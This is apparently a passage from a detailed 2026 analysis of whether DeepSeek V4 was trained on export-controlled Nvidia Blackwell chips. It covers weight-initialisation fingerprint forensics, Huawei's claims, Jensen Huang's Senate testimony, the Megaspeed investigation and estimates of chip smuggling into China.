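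Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut the price of V4-Pro later in the year as Huawei made more Ascend 950s. In May, DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent but did not say whether the supply of Huawei chips was the reason, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). A larger supply of these chips would make V4 cheaper to serve, but it would not show how DeepSeek trained the model.

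Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its chips for some of V4's training. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, specified that they were used for part of V4-Flash's training. According to a chart title in a report by the Chinese brokerage Soochow Securities (2026), Huawei's Ascend chips had been used in training Flash, while engineers were still adapting Pro for training on domestic chips.

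Huawei claimed only that its chips did part of Flash's pre-training, and it gave no figure. Flash accounts for about a fifth of the pre-training computation for the two models, so even if Huawei's chips had done all of Flash's pre-training, the chips used for the other four-fifths would still be unknown. Quartz (2026) wrote that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was not known.

The V4 report describes a method for moving data between the model's experts and says DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. The speed gains it lists are for running the model, including when a model generates answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released the method's code only for Nvidia's CUDA software. The test shows that DeepSeek's engineers had working Ascend systems, but it could have needed only a few.

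A group that included Huawei later post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This is good evidence that the chips can handle post-training at this scale. But the group started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained, so the experiment does not show which chips DeepSeek used. It also does not show that Ascend chips could handle pre-training, which takes far more computation and usually requires many more chips to work together for weeks.

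Huawei's statement is compatible with the Blackwell allegation, since DeepSeek could have trained part of Flash on Ascend chips and Pro on Blackwells. The statement only partly bears out the official's February prediction, because the public claim about Huawei chips came from Huawei and covered only part of the training.

### Could DeepSeek have used licensed H200s?

Reports that DeepSeek had clearance to buy H200s suggested that it might have a lawful source of advanced chips. But Beijing's approval alone would not have been enough, because a Chinese buyer also needed an American export licence. In February, the US official declined to tell Reuters whether Washington would let DeepSeek buy H200s. Disagreements over the terms in both countries were still holding up shipments when V4 came out in April.

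Licensed H200s came too late for V4. On 9 January 2026, six days before the US government set its formal terms for H200 sales to China, The Information reported that DeepSeek employees had already run initial tests of the model. If DeepSeek used H200s for V4, it rented them abroad or obtained them without a licence.

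## November 2026: the trace of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek V4's weights

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported finding traces of Blackwell chips in both versions of DeepSeek V4. He used only the weights that DeepSeek had published for download. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* is the first published technical evidence for the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, which had until then rested on unnamed officials and insiders.

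DePue found the trace in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. It dates from just before training, when software gives every weight a random starting value. The type of chip running the software affects which weight gets which value. Training then changes most of these values, but not all.

### How the chip affects the starting values

A computer calculates these random values from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same values. PyTorch, the software that most AI developers use to build models, lets them set the seed with one command so they can repeat an experiment.

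On a GPU, PyTorch splits the job among hundreds of thousands of threads, which run in parallel. A generator called Philox uses the seed to give each thread its own list of numbers. The threads take turns filling the positions in a block of weights, returning to the first thread after the last, until the block is full.

Suppose a block has 12 positions. In the table, A1 is the first number on thread A's list, A2 is the second, and B1 is the first number on thread B's list.

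| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

Both rows use the same seed and share nine of their 12 numbers, but only the first three are in the same place, because the extra thread shifts everything after them. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives DePue's own simplified example, in which changing from 48 threads to 40 leaves only 6% of the values in place.

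The number of threads depends on the chip. In PyTorch's public code, the file *rng_prims.py* points to the function that sets this number. For a large block of weights, the function multiplies the chip's number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) by the number of threads each can hold, which is 2,048 on all the chips below.

| Chip | SMs | Threads | DeepSeek model with this trace |
|---|---|---|---|
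| H20 | 78 | 159,744 | None of the three |
| A100 | 108 | 221,184 | None of the three |
| H100, H800 and H200 (server versions) | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

Only the first 270,336 positions, about 0.05% of a block of 500 million weights, would be the same on an H800 and a B200.

The chip's speed, memory and links to other chips do not affect the trace. The method therefore cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100, which both have 132 SMs, or a B200 from a B300.

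Some weights carry no trace of the chip used. For a block of fewer than about 160,000 weights, PyTorch uses only as many threads as it needs, so all the chips in the table produce the same arrangement. Some programmers also generate the starting values on an ordinary processor and copy them to the GPUs, to get the same results on every machine. The weights would then not show which GPUs they were copied to.

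### What is left after training

Training changes nearly every weight, but a few keep their starting values almost exactly. A language model has a table with a row of weights for each token it can read. Developers usually reserve some tokens for later use, and these never appear in the training text. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* explains that training leaves the weights for such tokens untouched. V4-Flash has several hundred such rows.

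The other weights have changed, but many still have a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to the report as quoted by Owen. A weight that started slightly above average is a little more likely to end up above average. The effect is far too small to see in one weight but is clear across millions.

The strength of such a match depends on the correlation between the published weights and the candidate starting values, and on how many weights the researcher compares. Correlation runs from 0 for unrelated numbers to 1 for a perfect match. For n unrelated numbers, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n. Researchers call this typical chance variation one sigma, so the strength is

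strength in sigma ≈ correlation × √n

With 100 million weights, a correlation of just 0.01 gives 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 sigma.

Other researchers have also found that initialisation leaves lasting traces. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a model initialised with seed 42 and trained on a public collection of web text. The researchers compared the model with its untrained version during training and still found a weak pattern from the starting weights, using models with a different seed as a control. They looked for the pattern in the model's internal activity, while DePue compared the weights directly.

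*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that models trained from different starting weights on the same text in the same order became harder to tell apart by their writing as training went on, up to one trillion tokens. The researchers tested this by having a classifier guess which model had written a passage. DeepSeek trained V4 on more than 30 times as much text, but a trace could still remain in its weights. Two models can come to write alike while their weights remain quite different, and more training cannot erase the starting values of a row that training never updates.

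### The search for the seed and the thread count

DeepSeek did not publish V4's seed, so DePue had to find the seed and the number of threads together. Owen describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Try many combinations of seed and thread count, and calculate the starting values each would have produced.
2. Choose the combination that best matches the pattern left in some of the published weights.
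3. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on other weights that played no part in the search.
4. For V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, generate the values again on real Blackwell chips.

The first step is possible because Philox can calculate any number on a thread's list without working through the earlier ones. To check a single weight, the researcher only needs to know which thread filled its position. If positions and threads are both numbered from zero, the thread's number is the remainder when the position is divided by the number of threads. Position 1,000,000, for example, belongs to thread 188,992 on an H800, thread 90,688 on a B200 and thread 66,112 on a GB200. Each thread would give a different value, and DePue could compare all three with the weight DeepSeek published.

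The third step guards against the common error of mistaking a chance fit for a real one. Anyone who tries enough combinations will find one that seems to fit, but one that fits only by luck is unlikely to fit weights that were not in the search.

### Whether the match could be luck

DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations and calculated that the best chance match among them should reach about 8 sigma. Anyone can check this figure. The probability that a single wrong combination scores above z sigma is, roughly, e^(−z²/2). With N combinations, the best chance score is about where one of them should exceed z:

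N × e^(−z²/2) = 1, so z = √(2 ln N)

For N = 6 trillion, ln N is 29.4, so z = √58.8 ≈ 7.7. This rule slightly overstates the answer, and a more exact calculation gives about 7.3, so DePue's figure of 8 was cautious. His count of combinations also has little effect on the result, since a count a thousand times as large would raise the rule's answer only from 7.7 to 8.5.

According to Unemployment Labs, the strongest evidence for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the report is 20 sigma. Even at 20 sigma, the chance that any of 6 trillion wrong combinations would score that high is less than 1 in 10^75.

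The highest score probably comes from untouched rows. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so if DePue measured strength as in the formula above, a score of 1,385 sigma requires at least 1.9 million weights that match almost perfectly. The 469 rows he tested in V4-Flash would contain that many if each had about 4,100 weights, a normal length for a model of its size.

These figures rule out chance, but the code could still contain a mistake, or something other than a Blackwell chip could produce the same arrangement. DePue therefore also tested the method on models whose hardware was already known, and on real chips.

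### Tests on known models and real chips

The developers of 24 of the models had publicly disclosed their hardware, and the method's results matched every disclosure. If the method were wrong about more than one model in eight, the probability of 24 correct results in a row would be at most about 4%. For example, Nvidia reported using the GB200 for one phase of training its Nemotron-3 Ultra, and that model's weights match a chip with 152 SMs.

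The method matches the newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun to Hopper, not Blackwell. He found no Nvidia trace in LongCat-2.0, which its developer, Meituan, says it trained on another kind of AI chip.

In a test on real chips, DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and compared the result with 469 rows of V4-Flash. Antipov (2026) reported in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that 461 of the rows matched with a correlation above 0.99, including 445 that were identical down to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. DePue also used a GB200 to reproduce all 13 rows of Kimi K3 that had kept their starting values.

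A mistake in the analysis is unlikely to have produced 445 identical rows, each with thousands of numbers, so V4-Flash is the strongest case of the six. DePue did not repeat the test for V4-Pro, where the evidence is the statistical match. The Kimi K3 test supports that match indirectly by showing that a GB200 arranges values as the method predicts for 152 SMs.

The trace in V3's weights matches Hopper, which is consistent with DeepSeek's account that it trained the model on H800s. This is new support for that account because it comes from the model rather than from DeepSeek's own figures. It rules out an A100 or H20 for the starting weights, as the V3 compute check did for the training. But H100s would have left the same trace, so the method cannot settle the January 2025 argument over whether DeepSeek had them.

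R1 cannot help either, because DeepSeek made it by training V3 further. Any trace in R1's weights would come from V3's starting values, whatever chips DeepSeek used to train R1.

### The AMD alternative

DePue identified one other way to get the same arrangement. AMD's MI300X can also run PyTorch, and its owner can limit it to 148 or 152 of its processing units. According to Owen, DePue confirmed that an MI300X limited this way arranges the values exactly as a Blackwell chip does.

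DePue told Nvidia and AMD chips apart by a tiny difference in how they carry out one calculation. In V4-Flash he found 377 values for which the two would give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither. If DeepSeek had used AMD chips, many of the 377 should have matched AMD's result, so this rules out AMD chips for V4-Flash.

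The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash. The differences are so small that the test works only on weights that training has hardly changed, and these models may have too few such weights. Kimi K3, for example, had only 13 usable rows.

DePue considers AMD very unlikely for these five, because a developer would have to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is more convincing for the 148-unit arrangement than for the 152-unit one, because an AMD MI300X has 304 processing units and splitting it into two equal halves gives exactly 152.

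There are other reasons to doubt that DeepSeek used AMD chips for V4-Pro. It developed the model alongside V4-Flash, which started on an Nvidia chip, and its technical report describes code written for Nvidia's streaming multiprocessors. The MI300X, like the Blackwell, is restricted from export to China, so using it would raise much the same legal questions.

### When the four companies changed chips

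The table shows when each of the four companies released its last model with a Hopper trace and its first with a Blackwell trace, counting only the models that Unemployment Labs lists.

| Company | Last Hopper trace | First Blackwell trace | Type of Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 | B200 or B300 for Flash, GB200 or GB300 for Pro |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
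| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

Different parts of a model can carry traces of different hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, mostly has the older Hopper trace, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot apparently added new weights to an existing model and generated them on a newer chip.

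The findings for the six models are not all independent, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training, in which case it inherited the trace.

The result for K3 fits Michael Kratsios's accusation in July that Moonshot had used GB300s. The weights point to a GB200 or GB300. If they had pointed to a B200 or B300, they would have contradicted him. But the analysis cannot confirm that any of the chips were in Thailand.

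*The Information* reported that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers to GB200 racks. V4-Flash's trace matches the chips in eight-chip servers, but V4-Pro's matches GB200s or GB300s, which fits that account less well. DeepSeek may have rented the GB200s or GB300s in another country, or the smugglers may have brought in some of the larger systems.

The trace also indicates that DeepSeek probably had access to Blackwells by late 2025. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and had reportedly begun testing it by early January. It must have generated the starting weights before training the model, and the training probably took at least two months if DeepSeek used a few thousand chips.

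### How many chips the training would have needed

Unemployment Labs also estimated the number of chips behind each model. For the two V4 models, the figures are:

| Model | Best estimate | Range | Assumed length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 Blackwells | 250–4,500 | Six to eight weeks |
| V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 Blackwells | 750–6,000 | Two to three months |

DePue calculated these numbers separately from the trace, using the same rule of thumb as the V3 compute check and assuming that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed. Training V4-Pro on B200s would take about 3.4 million GPU hours, which is about 2,400 chips running for 60 days or 1,600 for 90 days.

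The same calculation for V4-Flash gives about 650 to 900 chips, fewer than DePue's best estimate but well within his range. For V3, DePue's arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported.

The ranges are wide because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long the training took or how efficiently the chips ran. If they ran at 20% of peak instead of 35%, V4-Pro would have needed about 4,200 chips for 60 days. Antipov, writing four days after publication, put the estimate for V4-Pro at about 3,000 chips and noted that DePue himself had little confidence in these numbers.

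DePue estimated that the largest cluster would cost $150 million to $200 million, at about $70,000 per chip. He took this price from a *Wall Street Journal* report on a data centre in Malaysia that was installing about 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. His estimate assumes that the company bought its chips, but a company can use chips in someone else's data centre without buying them, as in the Malaysian example. His suggestion that the four companies have probably spent billions of dollars on export-controlled GPUs depends even more on this assumption.

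The estimates are similar to the "several thousand" Blackwells that *The Information* had reported, but this is weak support for its story. DePue's calculation assumes that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells, and it would give thousands of chips for any model of this size trained for a similar time.

### From starting values to training

The trace identifies the chip that generated the starting weights, but not the chips used for the months of training that followed. One Blackwell could in principle generate all of V4-Pro's starting weights, a block at a time, while training the model takes thousands of chips.

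Still, a model's starting values probably come from the same kind of chip it was trained on. Developers normally generate these values at the beginning of the training run, on the same machines, and have little reason to do it elsewhere. The 24 models with known hardware support this, because developers who name their hardware usually mean the chips they trained on, and the trace in the starting weights matched the named chips every time.

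The two V4 models also have traces of different kinds of Blackwell chip. If DeepSeek had a single Blackwell server for trying out software and trained V4 on H800s, both models would probably have the same trace. The difference is easier to explain if each model had its own cluster.

On the other hand, V4-Flash may itself be a model that DeepSeek started on one type of chip and partly trained on another. Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of Flash's training. The trace does not contradict this, since DeepSeek could have begun on Blackwells and moved part of the work to Huawei's chips, or used both at once. But it means that DeepSeek did not start Flash on Huawei hardware.

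Faking the trace would be easy, because software can imitate any number of threads without the chip, as DePue's own search did. But DeepSeek would gain nothing by falsely linking its model to a chip it was accused of using illegally. It had a much better reason to hide the trace, and a US official had predicted in February that it would remove any technical signs of American chips. It could have removed the clearest one by overwriting the unused rows before release. It didn't, which suggests that its engineers did not know the rows could identify a chip, or did not think it mattered.

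Unemployment Labs says that the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone violated the export controls. A B300 produces the same values in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia, whether its user owns or rents it. The trace therefore cannot distinguish smuggling from renting Blackwells abroad, which was generally lawful when DeepSeek made V4.

### Reactions

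DePue was less careful when he announced the results on X. In a post that PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that he had "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies had built their newest models on Blackwells. His report says that the trace supports this conclusion "without proving" it. The report's main findings also go further than its summary, describing the six models as reading as "Blackwell-trained".

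Many readers probably saw only the stronger version. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the findings strong evidence that the companies had used the chips for training. Emergent wrote that the patterns were consistent only with Blackwell, although DePue had not excluded AMD for five of the six models. The Polish magazine PC Format more cautiously called the evidence circumstantial.

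The report also appeared just as Jensen Huang was leaving Nvidia, and some outlets combined the two stories. Barmann (2026), in *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*, suggested that the scandal around Huang might go deeper than people had thought. The weights do not support that, because they do not show who sold the chips or what Nvidia knew. In Taiwan, 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳真完了？* (2026) made a similar link in its headline, but cited experts who warned that matching hardware is not evidence of an illegal purchase.

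DePue published his checking code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat part of the work. As of 16 November, according to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings. The test on V4-Flash is the easiest to repeat. Checking whether the rows match requires the published weights, the seed DePue found and a short rental of a B300. Repeating the whole search would take far more computing.

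Neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia is known to have responded to the technical claims. DeepSeek could do so by naming the chips it used to generate V4's starting weights and releasing the logs of the training run, which would normally record the type of GPU.

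## Late 2026: what US investigators have established

V4's weights suggest that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, but they don't show where the chips were. Investigators can look for evidence of their location in shipping records, data centres and witness accounts. In the autumn of 2026 the US government confirmed a criminal investigation of one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia, and Nvidia's chief executive conceded that smugglers were getting the company's chips into China. Almost everything that came out concerned smuggling in general rather than DeepSeek.

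### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November and regained it before the hearing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the chairman, Tim Scott, that to his regret he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had never said so publicly before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

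Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of such smuggling, as Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an earlier estimate of the trade, notes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). The table compares the admission with earlier statements by Huang and Nvidia.

| Date | Statement | Was it about DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huang sees no evidence that AI chips are being diverted to China | No |
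| June 2025 | DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s | Yes |
| December 2025 | Smuggling by way of sham data centres "seems far-fetched" | It answered a story about DeepSeek |
| October 2026 | Nvidia has counted every one of Megaspeed's chips | No |
| 3 December 2026 | Computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled | No |

Huang told the senators that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that rents computing power to Chinese customers, was diverting chips to China. He therefore knew of it in May 2025, when he denied seeing any evidence of diversion. The denial may have been literally true, since an investigation is not evidence, but it left out an important fact. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, six months before it called the smuggling alleged in the DeepSeek story far-fetched.

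In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. That could be true even if many customers had diverted chips without Nvidia noticing. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

The written statement does not mention DeepSeek. Scott complained in his opening remarks that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but he did not name the developers, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

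Senator Chris Van Hollen came closer to the allegation about V4 when he said that, according to press reports, Blackwells had reached China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied that the company would look into it with law enforcement and had no conclusions yet, according to Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (2026). So three weeks after Unemployment Labs reported its traces of Blackwell, Huang was no longer disputing that the chips might be in China.

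### Megaspeed

The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement in mid-November, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* gives the sequence of events. Officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. They later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

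Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, called him when the Singapore authorities were holding her. Nvidia's top lawyer then contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was going on, according to press reports that Grunewald cites. Senators wanted to know whether Nvidia had protected a favoured customer. Jensen Huang said his business team had handled the relationship with Megaspeed throughout.

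The main evidence of diversion is a gap between what Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia could find. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, which left about 50,000 missing. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

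Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It did not say how many it found there. At the hearing, Huang said site visits had produced no evidence for the claims against Megaspeed, but he said Nvidia was still learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press. A count at Megaspeed's own sites would miss any chips an affiliate had bought. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

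No public evidence ties Megaspeed to DeepSeek. Grunewald names one Chinese customer, Alibaba, which rented Megaspeed's servers in Southeast Asia. If DeepSeek was an unnamed customer, renting would generally have been lawful too, as long as Megaspeed was not really a Chinese company. That is in some doubt, because Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

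Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are unrelated to the 50,000 that Alexandr Wang and others attributed to DeepSeek in January 2025. Those were supposed to be Hopper chips, while most of Megaspeed's seem to be Blackwells. The missing chips would be a better match for V4, which DeepSeek was probably training around the time of the audit. A few thousand would have been enough to train it, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek got any.

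The audit casts some doubt on the review that Nvidia cited in June 2025 when it denied that DeepSeek had used H100s. Nvidia was checking a direct customer, Megaspeed, at the US government's request, and still could not account for more than a third of the chips at first.

### The stalled Commerce Department cases

In 2025, dozens of Commerce Department inquiries into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. The department normally investigates export violations itself, but investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," said one former official quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

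Former officials had already accused the Commerce Department of failing to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. They also called Lutnick's leadership chaotic, so some may have had other grievances against him.

In the joint statement, the department says it was requesting records in the Megaspeed case in May 2025 and later inspected the company. By that account, at least one inquiry was active in the year when others reportedly stalled. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, and the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

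The department had reportedly been looking into DeepSeek since January 2025, but it is not known whether that inquiry was among those that stalled. The lack of published findings after nearly two years would be slight evidence in DeepSeek's favour if officials had been free to investigate, but no evidence either way if their superiors had stopped them.

### Estimates of the whole trade

Because so few cases have been completed, the scale of smuggling can only be estimated. The most detailed estimate is from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power for AI. Chips are converted to H100 equivalents by their 8-bit speed, so a B200 counts as more than two H100s.

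Epoch AI reached the figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways and combining the results.

| | Chips leaving the legal supply chain | Chips on sale inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Indictments and press reports covering about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s | Number of dealers multiplied by chips sold per dealer |
| Adjusted down for | False allegations, and chips that never reached China | Not applicable |
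| Adjusted up for | Undetected smuggling: about 25% comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80% | Chips that bypass dealers, about 18% |
| Median, in H100s | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

Epoch AI's detection rate is close to a guess, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate changes eightfold between the lowest and highest rates in the range.

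The starting list is also uncertain. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips make up nearly 40% of the list's computing power, and Nvidia has since said that it found substantially all of them. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them had gone to China, in which case the list's total would fall to about 171,000 H100s before any adjustment.

Other entries are inferences. The list has 10,000 H100s for Aperia and 5,600 for Li Ming in the Singapore fraud case, at $250 million and $140 million. The two amounts add up to the $390 million that prosecutors gave, and each works out to $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI seems to have divided the money by a typical price, since officials have not published which chips the servers contained.

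Epoch AI's list may also be too short. According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the list's total, though the figure may include some of the chips Megaspeed bought.

Epoch AI has also looked for smuggling through Malaysia in official trade figures. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference gives the estimate of more than $3 billion in smuggled chips.

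Smuggling could produce such a gap, because someone sending banned servers out of Malaysia has good reason to disguise them, while the buyer can declare them honestly in China, which does not enforce American export rules. But trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone may appear in one country's statistics and not the other's. Also, not every server contains AI chips.

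If the whole gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for a US case over Super Micro servers. This number may overlap with the larger estimate, so adding them could count some chips twice.

Outsiders can trace very little of this trade through documents. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is around the price of one eight-chip server.

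### What the totals mean for DeepSeek

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, about half of them Blackwells. If smuggling took place on this scale, DeepSeek could easily have obtained enough chips for V4. Unemployment Labs' best estimates for the two versions of V4 add up to 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells, or 2% to 3% of the Blackwells smuggled that year. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 110,000 chips of all kinds, DeepSeek would have needed 5% to 7% of the Blackwells, assuming they still made up about half the total.

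The alleged diversions also began early enough that they could have supplied DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI, the indictment in the Super Micro case describes diversions of B200s, which are Blackwell chips, from April 2025, and DeepSeek probably had access to Blackwells by late that year.

DeepSeek also would not have needed its own network of shell companies and dismantled data centres, like the one The Information described. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, and the B200 was widely available from dealers in China by mid-2025. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that companies there advertise restricted chips openly on their websites and in catalogues.

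The same reasoning applies to the H100s that DeepSeek allegedly had when it made V3 and R1. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 169,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000. The 10,000 H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate would be about 6% of the central figure.

All this makes the allegation more plausible, because many Chinese buyers seem to have done what the accusers describe. But it does not show that DeepSeek was one of them. For V4, the amount of smuggling also has to be compared with the amount of renting, and Epoch AI left chips rented abroad out of its estimate.

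If smugglers brought 140,000 Blackwells into China and Chinese companies rented another 140,000 abroad, then without other evidence, a Chinese model trained on Blackwells would be equally likely to have been trained on smuggled or rented chips. If only 40,000 were smuggled, the chance that it was trained on smuggled chips would fall to 40,000 ÷ 180,000, or about 22%.

The rental figure in this example is invented, but the real one is probably large. One data centre in Malaysia was installing about 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance to use. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

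Determining which of the two routes DeepSeek used therefore requires evidence about DeepSeek itself. So far that evidence consists of accounts from The Information's six unnamed sources and from the official who told Reuters that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The estimates make those accounts easier to believe, but they are not a substitute for an invoice, a serial number or a named witness.

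### DeepSeek's legal position

As of early December 2026, US authorities do not appear to have charged DeepSeek over its chips, named it in an indictment or put it under export sanctions. Epoch AI's table of alleged diverters also does not include the company, but the table lists sellers and middlemen, and DeepSeek would have been a buyer.

American prosecutors have so far concentrated on suppliers. In the largest case, they charged several people at the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in connection with $2.5 billion worth of servers that allegedly went to a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The passages that Epoch AI quotes trace the servers to a network of brokers but do not identify a final user.

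Prosecutors have practical reasons to start with suppliers. They can arrest a server maker's employees in California, but not engineers in Hangzhou. To make a case against DeepSeek, they would also have to show that it knew the chips were illegal exports. This would be easier with Blackwells in China than with H800s, which a buyer might have assumed had arrived before the ban.

The Commerce Department would need less evidence to put DeepSeek on its Entity List. A listing would restrict what suppliers could sell to the company, but it would not be a finding that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips.
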